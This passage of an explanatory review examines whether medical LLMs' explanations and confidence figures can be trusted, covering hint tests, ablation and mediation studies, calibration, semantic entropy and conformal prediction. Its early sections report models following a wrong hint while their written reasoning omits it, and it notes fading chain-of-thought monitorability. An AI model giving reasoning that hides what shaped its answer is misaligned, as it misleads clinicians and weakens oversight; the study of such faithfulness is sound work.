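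When the hint was right, the models got 99% or 100% of the questions right. The table shows what happened when it was wrong.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

These models could answer most of the questions correctly, but a one-line hint was enough to make them argue for a wrong answer. Afolabi and colleagues concede that this may be unsurprising, since companies train such models to follow instructions and the hint came from the user. The failure to mention the hint is more worrying, because a clinician who read the reasoning from ChatGPT-5 or Gemini would have found medical arguments for a wrong answer and no sign that it came from the hint.

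Claude mentioned wrong hints about half the time, but it followed them in 80% of cases whether it mentioned them or not. Mentioning a hint didn't make its answers better, though it would have given a careful reader a chance to discount them. Claude mentioned none of the correct hints, so a reader could not have assumed that there was no hint just because Claude didn't mention one.

The software that counted these mentions searched for phrases such as "based on the hint". It matched human judgement on the answers the researchers checked by hand, but it could have missed less explicit mentions, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

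Afolabi and colleagues also repeated Turpin's experiment with the position of the correct option. After three examples in which the answer was always B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. None of their explanations mentioned the position, but it had hardly any influence on the answers, so leaving it out did not make the explanations misleading. This weakness in models from 2023 may therefore have largely disappeared by 2025, at least for this kind of question.

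*MedOmni-45°* (2025), by Ji, Guo and colleagues, tested models' medical reasoning under seven kinds of hint. It scored the models on accuracy, whether they acknowledged a misleading cue, and whether they resisted it. According to Afolabi and colleagues' summary of the results, no model combined good performance with safety.

All of this evidence comes from exam questions with an obvious hint attached. Real clinical notes contain many subtler hints, such as a colleague's provisional diagnosis or the drugs the patient already takes. A model should often use these hints, but a clinician who wants an independent second opinion needs to know when it has done so.

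### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests overstate the problem. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and a few sentences can report only some of it. A chain of thought that leaves out the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false. They tested this on open models, using school science and general knowledge questions but no clinical ones.

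Researchers gave three small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". Consistent with earlier findings, at least 80% of the models' chains of thought failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. The researchers then replaced each chain that omitted the hint with three dots and let the model answer again. In many settings, the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one it changed 60% of the time. The text had influenced those answers even though it omitted the hint.

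Each question was also asked many times to measure how often at least one chain of thought mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90%. A 13% chance of a mention in each attempt would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 89%. At that rate, a clinician who asks once would see the hint mentioned about one time in eight. The chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting of the prompt.

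Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the influence that passes through the written reasoning from the influence that bypasses it. Let P be the probability of the answer that the hint suggests. Then

direct effect = P(hint, original reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, hinted reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

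In an invented example, the hint is a consultant's order, and the model gives "transfuse" a probability of 30% when the note doesn't include it. Adding the order but keeping the "original reasoning", which the model wrote without seeing the order, raises the probability to 45%, a direct effect of 15 percentage points. Leaving the order out but inserting the "hinted reasoning", which the model wrote when it could see the order, raises the probability from 30% to 60%, an indirect effect of 30 points. Most of the order's influence therefore passes through the reasoning, although the reasoning never mentions the order.

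For the three small models and the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero on every set of questions. Its size relative to the direct effect varied with the model and the hint. So chains of thought that don't mention a hint often help determine the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards.

The study identified omissions by using another LLM to judge whether a chain of thought mentioned the hint, but this judge was unreliable. In the researchers' own check, it found only 31% of the true mentions, and 64% of the mentions it reported were wrong. The researchers repeated the test with the three dots on cases where no word of the hint appeared, and the findings held. The count over repeated attempts is more vulnerable to these errors, because every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to report a mention that isn't there.

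The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete reasoning matters less to a clinician than to a researcher. If the order for blood was a mistake, reasoning that was influenced by it but doesn't mention it is just as dangerous under either description. This is consistent with Zaman and Srivastava, who say that some chains of thought are unfaithful, but that failing to mention a hint is not enough to prove it.

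### Removing the reasons a model cites

For the ablation test, Afolabi and colleagues asked the same three models for up to five reasoning steps per question, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked again. The answer changed for about 10% of the steps in ChatGPT-5, 11% in Gemini and 12% in Claude. The researchers take this as a sign that the models often made up their reasons after reaching an answer.

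One of their examples suggests another explanation. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and his white blood cells contain large bubbles full of microbes. The correct diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. A model cited the infections, the colouring and the blood cells as its reasons. The researchers then redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but this removed almost no information, because the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". Even with every mention of infections removed, a doctor could have been fairly sure of the diagnosis from the silver hair and the blood cells.

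Removing facts one at a time measures whether each was *necessary*, but good diagnoses rarely depend on a single finding. For example, the transfusion program from the discussion of SHAP recommends a transfusion for low haemoglobin *or* symptoms, and the patient has both. An explanation that cites both facts is completely faithful, but it scores 0 out of 2 because removing either fact leaves the other, and the advice doesn't change. If the program required both facts, the same explanation would score 2 out of 2.

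Barez and colleagues describe evidence that LLMs often have several internal routes to the same conclusion, so when an experimenter blocks one, another takes over. They also warn that edited text can be unlike the model's usual input, in which case the answer may change only because the input is unfamiliar.

Accuracy fell after reasoning steps were removed in all three models, from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT-5, 86% to 78% for Claude and 89% to 84% for Gemini. These figures don't support Afolabi and colleagues' further claim that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. For ChatGPT-5, removing a step turned a right answer wrong 5% of the time and a wrong answer right 31% of the time, but the first rate comes from 92 questions and the second from only 8. Over all 100 questions, removals did harm in about 4.6% of cases (0.92 × 5%) and good in about 2.5% (0.08 × 31%).

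### Right answers with low scores

A larger ablation study followed in September 2026. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, had each model name five clinical concepts behind its answer, and removed the explicit mention of each concept in turn. Their score is the share of the cited concepts whose removal changed the answer:

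score = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts)

Bolla and colleagues report an average score of 23.3%, or slightly more than one concept in five, although their breakdowns by model and by correctness both average about 25%. Correct answers had a lower average score (21.2%) than incorrect ones (39.8%). The more consistently a model answered a question over ten repeated runs, the lower its score tended to be, with a correlation of −0.47. They conclude that models may reach right answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language, and that a model which always gives the same answer may be repeating a shortcut rather than reasoning consistently.

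That would be an important finding for hospitals, because accuracy and consistency are the easiest things for them to test. But the finding depends on what the score measures, and the study's own worked example gives reasons for doubt.

The patient is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large artery leaving the heart where there should be two. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks which finding is most likely on further evaluation. GPT-4o mini chose low parathyroid hormone, because it suspected DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can affect the face, the heart and the parathyroid glands. It cited five concepts:

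| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Bolla and colleagues' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (the jaw and palate) | Unchanged | Unused |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed to "double bubble sign", a sign of a blocked bowel | Causal |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Causal |

The score is 3/5, or 60%, and Bolla and colleagues describe the two unused concepts as rationalisations made after the fact.

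Without the jaw and palate findings, the baby still has a heart defect typical of DiGeorge syndrome, so a doctor might well keep the diagnosis. It would be odd to conclude from this that the doctor had never used those findings. Doctors associate lithium in pregnancy with a malformation of the tricuspid valve, and one of the wrong options was a tricuspid abnormality, so the mother's lithium is probably there to tempt people into choosing that option. A model that considered the lithium and rejected it would have good reason to mention it, and its answer should not change when the lithium is removed.

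The last two verdicts in the table are stranger. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own conclusion. The question as Bolla and colleagues print it doesn't name the syndrome, so there was nothing to remove, yet the answer changed. Hypoparathyroidism appears only as the answer option "Low PTH". If the researchers removed that option, the model had to choose something else, and if they didn't, the question was again unchanged. Of the three concepts that count as causal, only the heart defect is a finding about the patient.

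### Answers that change anyway

In the tests of repeatability, models' answers also changed when nothing relevant had changed. GPT-4o mini's answer about this newborn was unstable. When the researchers reworded the question in three ways without altering its clinical content, one rewording made the model switch its answer to a deletion on chromosome 5.

Random variation between runs could by itself produce the link between inconsistency and high scores. Suppose a model answers A in 95% of runs and B in the rest. A second run will differ from the first 9.5% of the time. With the 60–40 split discussed earlier, the figure is 48%. An experimenter who deleted an irrelevant word before each second run would record scores of 9.5% and 48%, and would conclude that the less consistent model was five times as faithful.

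To rule this out, researchers have to rerun the unaltered question, or delete something irrelevant, and subtract the changes that happen anyway. Bolla and colleagues describe no such control, but their figures allow a rough estimate of those changes. If a model gives its most frequent answer in a share *p* of runs, the next run matches the first with a probability of at most *p*, so a plain rerun will change the answer at least 1 − *p* of the time.

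| Model | Correct | Consistency (*p*) | Cited concepts that changed the answer | Minimum change from a plain rerun (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 92% | 33% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 83% | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 73% | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 92% | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 96% | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 91% | 13% | 9% |

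On average, rerunning the model would by itself change at least 12% of answers, about half of the measured effect. For OpenBioLLM, reruns could account for nearly all of the effect. This estimate assumes that the ablation runs were as random as the repeated runs, which used a temperature of 0.7. Bolla and colleagues don't report the temperature for the ablations. At temperature 0, random variation would be much lower, but any small edit could still change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

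The same reasoning may explain why wrong answers scored higher than right ones. Models' answers tend to be less stable on questions that are hard for them, and more of those answers are wrong. Easy questions often have several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so removing one doesn't change the answer. Bolla and colleagues found the lowest scores on easy questions. MiniMax, for example, scored 3.5% on easy ones and 38.2% on hard ones, although only 23 questions counted as hard.

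Noise probably doesn't fully explain these scores. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma all scored well above the minimum for a plain rerun, so at least some of the concepts they cited seem to have affected their answers. But we can't tell from the study how many of the other concepts were false reasons and how many were true reasons whose removal changed nothing because other cues supported the same answer. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that removing a term can leave redundant cues in place and that their score measures how sensitive the output is, without establishing what happened inside the model.

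Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Overlap here means the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two, so two lists of five with one concept in common would score 1/9, or 11%. Bolla and colleagues warn that models may therefore agree on an answer for different reasons. But when the same model answered the same question again, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% by the same measure, even though the full text of its reasoning stayed similar. Much of the mismatch may come from wording, if "cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel" count as different concepts.

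### Better ablations

*Walk the Talk?* (2025), by Matton and colleagues, uses more careful edits. According to Bolla and colleagues, a second LLM rewrites the question, replacing the original fact with a realistic alternative, and a statistical model then estimates how much each concept affects the answers. For the 58-year-old, the haemoglobin might be changed to 13 rather than deleted. Replacing the fact avoids confusing the model with damaged notes and removes the fact more thoroughly than redacting one phrase. It doesn't solve the problem of backup reasons, because under the "or" rule a patient with normal haemoglobin and symptoms would still get a transfusion.

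A hospital could deal with the remaining problems by running more tests. It could submit the original and edited notes ten times each. If "transfuse" drops from ten runs to one, the edit clearly mattered, but a drop from six to five could easily be chance. The hospital could also remove facts in pairs, which would expose the "or" rule. Five cited facts make ten pairs, so testing each pair ten times would take 100 runs for one patient, which is feasible when choosing a model but hardly practical during a ward round.

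### Taking away the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested reasoning without relying on what the models cited. They replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. Six models then answered both versions, writing out their reasoning each time.

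When the correct diagnosis is missing from the options, a model that works out the diagnosis first should find that none of them matches, while one that picks the option most often associated with such a case will choose a wrong one. Accuracy fell in every model, by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 (from 93% to 84%), 16 for o3-mini and 38 for Llama 3.3 70B (from 81% to 43%). DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two models built for extended reasoning, had the smallest losses.

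Bedi and colleagues read the losses as a sign of pattern matching. This is plausible, but "None of the other answers" is also harder to choose, because one has to rule out every other option. No group of doctors answered the same altered questions, so we don't know how large a loss good reasoning would produce. The study also compared only the final answers, so it doesn't establish whether the chains of thought misdescribed how the models chose. It shows that several models could write step-by-step reasoning and still depend heavily on the list of options. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

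### What readers notice

Afolabi and colleagues also studied how people judge the models' answers. They took 30 questions that members of the public had posted on r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit, and had their three models each write a short reply to every question. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 replies on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each reply.

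| Rating (average) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
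| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness among the three models. The laypeople trusted all three almost equally, although they found ChatGPT-5's advice easier to act on and harder to read. Their trust in a reply correlated with its medical accuracy for Gemini (0.47), but only weakly for Claude (0.12) and ChatGPT-5 (0.03). For ChatGPT-5, trust correlated more strongly with the physicians' ratings of the reply's logical consistency (0.50). These correlations are rough, because there were only 30 replies per model and the raters agreed only moderately. They fit the worry that readers without medical training respond to how coherent an argument is.

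The study's summary describes the physicians as assessing the faithfulness of the explanations, but they couldn't have done so. They saw a question and a reply, and nothing in a reply reveals what produced it. They could spot one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the text contains a mistake that the conclusion quietly corrects, and they flagged this in at most 3.3% of their ratings for any model. (Whether explanations improve clinicians' own decisions is a separate question.)

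### Relying on chain of thought anyway

Many researchers already treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose summaries mentioned chain of thought, and used GPT-4o to sort them by how much they relied on it. In 21.7% of them, a central claim would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect the model's computation. Among the medical papers, which the researchers also checked by hand, the share was 14 out of 35, or 40%. Typical examples are diagnostic systems that their builders call transparent because they produce step-by-step rationales in line with medical knowledge. The medical sample is small and leaves out medical AI research that doesn't use chain of thought.

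Barez and colleagues ask researchers to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful before calling the system interpretable, and to publish the results with the claim. They don't want people to stop using chains of thought. They also argue that accepting unfaithful explanations encourages too much trust and can hide systematic errors. This is their response to the view that such explanations can still be useful. On that view, a model might get a diagnosis right by recalling a similar case and then justify it from the textbook, and the justification would still help a doctor check the diagnosis.

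A doctor can judge whether the written argument is medically sound, however the model produced it, but can't use it to rule out a mistaken order or a racial bias behind the advice.

Written reasoning is more likely to show how the model reached its answer when the problem is too hard to solve without it, because the text then has to be part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought may be more faithful on such tasks, and suggest judging them task by task. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their pretraining improves, so such problems may become rarer. Deciding whether to transfuse the 58-year-old takes one comparison and a judgement about fluid, so a capable model may not need to write anything down.

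## Can a confidence figure replace an explanation?

When a model's reasons are missing or unreliable, a hospital could ask for a confidence figure instead. Suppose a model recommends a transfusion for the 58-year-old and gives its confidence as 90%. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If the model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

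A well-calibrated confidence figure describes how often a model is right across many answers, but the clinician has one patient. It also doesn't show which facts the model used. Two models could both have well-calibrated confidence of 90%, even if one relied on the patient's haemoglobin and the other copied the consultant's order. A clinician worried about fluid overload still wouldn't know whether the model had taken the patient's heart failure into account. At best, the figure can help clinicians decide which answers to check.

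### Two things a good figure must do

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 questions at 90% confidence and 40 at 70%. If it gets 48 of the 60 right (80%) and 28 of the 40 (70%), the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

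A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence figures are no help in finding its wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time would have an ECE of zero if it reported 70% for every answer. The figures can help find wrong answers only if right answers tend to get higher ones. The AUC measures how often a right answer gets a higher figure than a wrong one, and guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

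A method for estimating confidence can be good at separating right answers from wrong ones and still be poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compared such methods on medical image questions. The method that uses the probability of the answer label was among the best at separating right from wrong for 11 of 12 models, but among the worst calibrated for several.

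### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, the newest from 2024, on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. Every model's typical stated confidence was 90 or more out of 100. The AUC, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, so for some models the figure was barely better than chance.

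Newer models are better calibrated. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060 and an accuracy of 88.6%, while GPT-5 had an average ECE of 0.063 and an accuracy of 91.1%. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094.

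The two best results may be close to the lowest the test could record. If 100 questions fall into four equal bins and a perfectly calibrated model gets about 90% right in each, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.05. The differences between specialties are harder to attribute to chance. Averaged over the models, the ECE was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident.

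In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues also found GPT-5 well calibrated on 500 ordinary exam questions. They then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Chose "insufficient information" after the change | Average stated confidence after the change |
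|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | nearly 100% |

The test is somewhat unfair because removing the correct option takes no information out of the question, so a model that has worked out the missing answer has good reason to reject "insufficient information" too. Still, GPT-5 mostly picked wrong answers, and its confidence was only 12 points lower than when the correct answer was listed. Its good calibration depended on having the correct answer on the list, and clinicians' questions usually come without a list.

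Confidence figures can be less reliable for free-text answers. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) tested older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found almost no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy (0.124 at most). The models gave 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence.

### Reading the probabilities instead

On a multiple-choice question, the software can instead report the token probability of the chosen letter. Bentegeac and colleagues found that this separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. The AUC for token probability ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 across the nine models. For GPT-4o it was 0.87, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence.

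Token probabilities can greatly overstate how often a model is right. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,816 English-language medical exam questions. The model gave its chosen answer letter an average probability of 95%, but only 56% of its answers were right.

*Temperature scaling* corrects much of this by recalculating the probabilities at a temperature fitted on questions with known answers. Qwen's fitted temperature was about 8.7. At that temperature, if one of two options leads by 10 points in raw score, its probability drops from 99.995% to 76%. Scaling doesn't change the model's answers, but it lowered the ECE from 0.388 to 0.068.

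The same correction gave Jais, a model built for Arabic, an ECE of 0.042 on the English questions. Jais got only 37% of them right, and its AUC was 0.60. After scaling, most of its probabilities were close to what guessing would give, so they were well calibrated but of little use for finding errors.

Hospitals often can't get these probabilities. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI does not release them for its reasoning models. The probabilities are also hard to interpret for a written recommendation. A model divides probability between "transfuse one unit" and "give one unit of red cells" although they mean the same thing, so a low figure may reflect only a choice of words.

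### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Agreement between runs needs no access to probabilities. A hospital can ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears, but someone has to decide which answers count as the same. *Semantic entropy*, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, automates that decision:

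1. Run the model several times on the same question, with some randomness.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Calculate the spread over the groups, SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

When the token probabilities are unavailable, P(c) is the share of runs in the group. Suppose 15 runs about the 58-year-old produce nine versions of "transfuse", three of "observe" and three of "give iron". With logarithms to base 10, the entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.41. It would be 0 if all 15 answers meant the same thing and 1.18 if each meant something different.

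Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, including questions from the life sciences. The average AUC was 0.69 when entropy was calculated without that grouping.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, used the method as a filter on 706 questions about medical images. They ran each question 15 times and discarded questions whose answers had an entropy above 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. The filter removed about 262 wrong answers and 110 right ones, leaving 79 wrong answers. Processing one question cost about $0.72 and would take about six seconds.

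Part of the improvement came from dropping the hardest kinds of question. Only 11 of 125 questions about abnormalities passed the filter, and GPT-4o got four of those right. On questions about the type of scan, which were easy, accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 84.2%.

The threshold also has to suit the question. If the only possible answers are "transfuse" and "don't transfuse", a split of nine to six has an entropy of 0.29 and passes the threshold. A hospital would need a much stricter threshold for yes-or-no decisions.

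### A list with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single figure with a list of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Mariya's version works like this:

1. Run the model on m past cases with known answers.
2. Give each case the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. Here α is the accepted error rate.
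4. For a new patient, list every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 past cases and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.85, so the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a breathless patient, the model gives heart failure 55%, pneumonia 24%, a clot in the lung 16% and asthma 5%, so the list contains the first three.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score together with the other 99. If the patient comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces long lists. Mariya's lists met their targets almost exactly in all 24 settings, but at the 90% level, Qwen's lists for the English questions contained 2.5 of the four options on average,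 and about a quarter contained all four.

The 90% is also an average over patients like those in the past cases. Suppose the lists contain the right diagnosis for 92% of 900 patients with common diseases and 72% of 100 with rare ones. The overall rate is 90%, but the list for a patient with a rare disease is much less likely to contain the right diagnosis.

Mariya's results are uneven. Coverage, the share of lists containing the right answer, ranged from 81% to 96% across the English subjects. A doctor would probably trust a one-answer list most, but Qwen's were right only 84% to 87% of the time in English and 71% to 78% in Arabic.

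Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, studied the problem in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, using models other than LLMs. They tried two standard methods, one calibrated on all patients together and one on each subgroup separately. In 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target, at least one method fell short for the group at highest risk. For patients with more severe dementia in one cohort, the 90% ranges from the method calibrated on all patients contained the true values at only 82.5% of visits, though there were just 40 visits.

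Calibrating on a subgroup alone requires at least 19 past patients for a 95% guarantee, because with n patients, even a threshold set at the highest score covers the next one with a probability of only n / (n + 1). Zhong and colleagues restored the target coverage for nearly every high-risk group by combining methods, but some ranges became about twice as wide. They also point out that nobody can guarantee coverage for every individual without further assumptions.

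Conformal prediction in this form needs a fixed set of possible answers, which a free-text recommendation lacks. The length of the list it produces may also fail to reflect missing evidence. Machcha and colleagues found that removing key details from exam questions raised the models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. An extra option can lengthen a list by itself, but the small rise when details were missing is worrying because real clinical notes are often incomplete.

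### Doubt about a single word

A figure for a whole answer can't show which part is doubtful. In *Reverse Probing* (2026), Xiao, Soni and Wang estimate uncertainty for each token of an existing discharge summary. They pass the summary through an open LLM twice, once with the hospital record and once without it, and compare the probabilities of each token:

log p(token with record) − log p(token without record)

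Suppose the summary tells a patient to continue metoprolol, a heart drug. If the record mentions the drug, the probability of the word "metoprolol" might rise from 1% to 60%, a difference of 4.1 in natural logarithms. If it doesn't, the probability might stay at 1%, a difference of 0. A classifier combines this comparison with hundreds of other measurements from inside the model and flags tokens that the record may not support.

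Xiao and colleagues tested the method on 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by an LLM, in which medical experts had marked the unsupported passages. They scored it by average precision, which is high when most flagged tokens are unsupported. On the doctors' summaries, the best result was 0.60, against 0.09 for the strongest of eight rival methods with the same model. Random flags would score about 0.07. On the LLM's summaries, where errors were rarer, the best result was 0.31, against 0.21 for the strongest rival. With the two largest models, the advantage on the LLM's summaries almost disappeared.

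Reverse Probing had an advantage in the comparison because it learned from the experts' labels and most of the other methods did not. It measures how one model responds to a finished text, whoever wrote it, so it doesn't measure how confident the writer was. Still, a flag on "metoprolol" gives a clinician something specific to check, unlike a 90% confidence figure for the whole summary.

LLMs can also omit doubt expressed in clinical text. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested three LLMs on 1,200 clinical documents and found that they often preserved less than half of the original expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible pneumonia". A later reader or another model may then treat a suspicion as a diagnosis.

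### Sending doubtful cases to a person

The best argument for confidence figures is that they can help identify which answers a person should check. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when its token probability was above the best threshold and 66% of the time when it was below. A hospital using that threshold would send about 283 of every 1,000 questions to a person, including 96 of the 110 wrong answers, and would miss the other 14. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same questions they tested it on.

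Mariya's ranking of answers by confidence also worked well for Qwen in English. Its error rate was 44% on all questions but 10% on the 20% with the highest confidence. For Jais, the same selection reduced the error rate only from 63% to 45%, so a hospital would have to test the confidence figure on its own model and cases. But nobody has shown that importance scores, attribution graphs or written reasoning can identify doubtful cases this reliably. A hospital with too few specialists to check every answer may be safer relying on a tested confidence threshold than on explanations.

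### Consistently wrong

Confidence figures miss the errors that a model makes confidently. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, and say it does not help when a model has learned something false. Wienholt and colleagues describe a case where GPT-4o misidentified a type of MRI scan with an entropy of zero, much as it had kept missing the bile duct infection in the repeatability tests.

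*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) measured confidence by agreement between runs, and also found that models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident despite low accuracy. Checking an answer with a different company's model may not help either, because different model families made identical errors on the hardest questions in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026).

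A confidence figure can be well calibrated without showing the basis for a recommendation. Suppose consultants' orders for blood are right 95% of the time, and a model copies them. Its answer would be the same in every run, giving an entropy of zero, and if it reported 95% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated. The figure would still be 95% when a consultant ordered blood for the wrong patient. A clinician who knew that the advice was copied from the order would know to check the order.

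## Can fixed rules and calculators supply the missing reasoning?

A hospital can combine an LLM with an ordinary program that handles the parts of a decision that follow fixed rules and records its steps, as MYCIN did. Researchers call these combinations hybrid or *neurosymbolic* systems, because they join a neural network to a program that works with explicit symbols and rules. There are several designs, and each lets people check a different part of the process that leads from a patient's data to a recommendation.

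### The LLM extracts and a calculator computes

Doctors use a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It has seven inputs: age, sex, heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, previous stroke and artery disease. A hospital could automate it like this:

1. The LLM reads the patient's notes and fills in the seven inputs.
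2. A calculator looks up the points for each input and adds them.
3. The screen shows the inputs, the points and the total.

The calculator's arithmetic can be checked, but its inputs are still an LLM's predictions. If the LLM gets each input right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right for about 87% of patients (0.98⁷). For the other 13%, the calculator adds correctly, but at least one input is wrong. Suppose a 60-year-old man has heart failure and high blood pressure, which give him 2 points. Guidelines generally recommend an anticoagulant at that score. If the LLM misses the high blood pressure, he gets 1 point and a weaker recommendation.

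Real errors may not be independent. If they all fell on the same patients, 98% of patients would have all seven inputs correct, compared with 86% if no patient had more than one error. Longer scores give the LLM more chances to make a mistake. With 20 inputs and independent errors, it would get every input right for only 67% of patients.

The clinician can at least check seven short facts against the record, which is much easier than working out what a few paragraphs of advice are based on. Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because confirming "high blood pressure: no" may mean searching the whole record.

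### What happens on real calculators

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests LLMs on this kind of task. Each question pairs a patient note with a clinical value to calculate. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a version with 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 calculators. Some calculators add up points for the criteria a patient meets, and others apply an equation. A later benchmark, *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025), covers more than 700 tasks.

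In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid system for a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench. GPT-5.5 looked up each calculator's rules, wrote them as a Python program, tested the program on eight solved examples and revised it up to four times. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then extracted the inputs from each patient note, and the program computed the answer.

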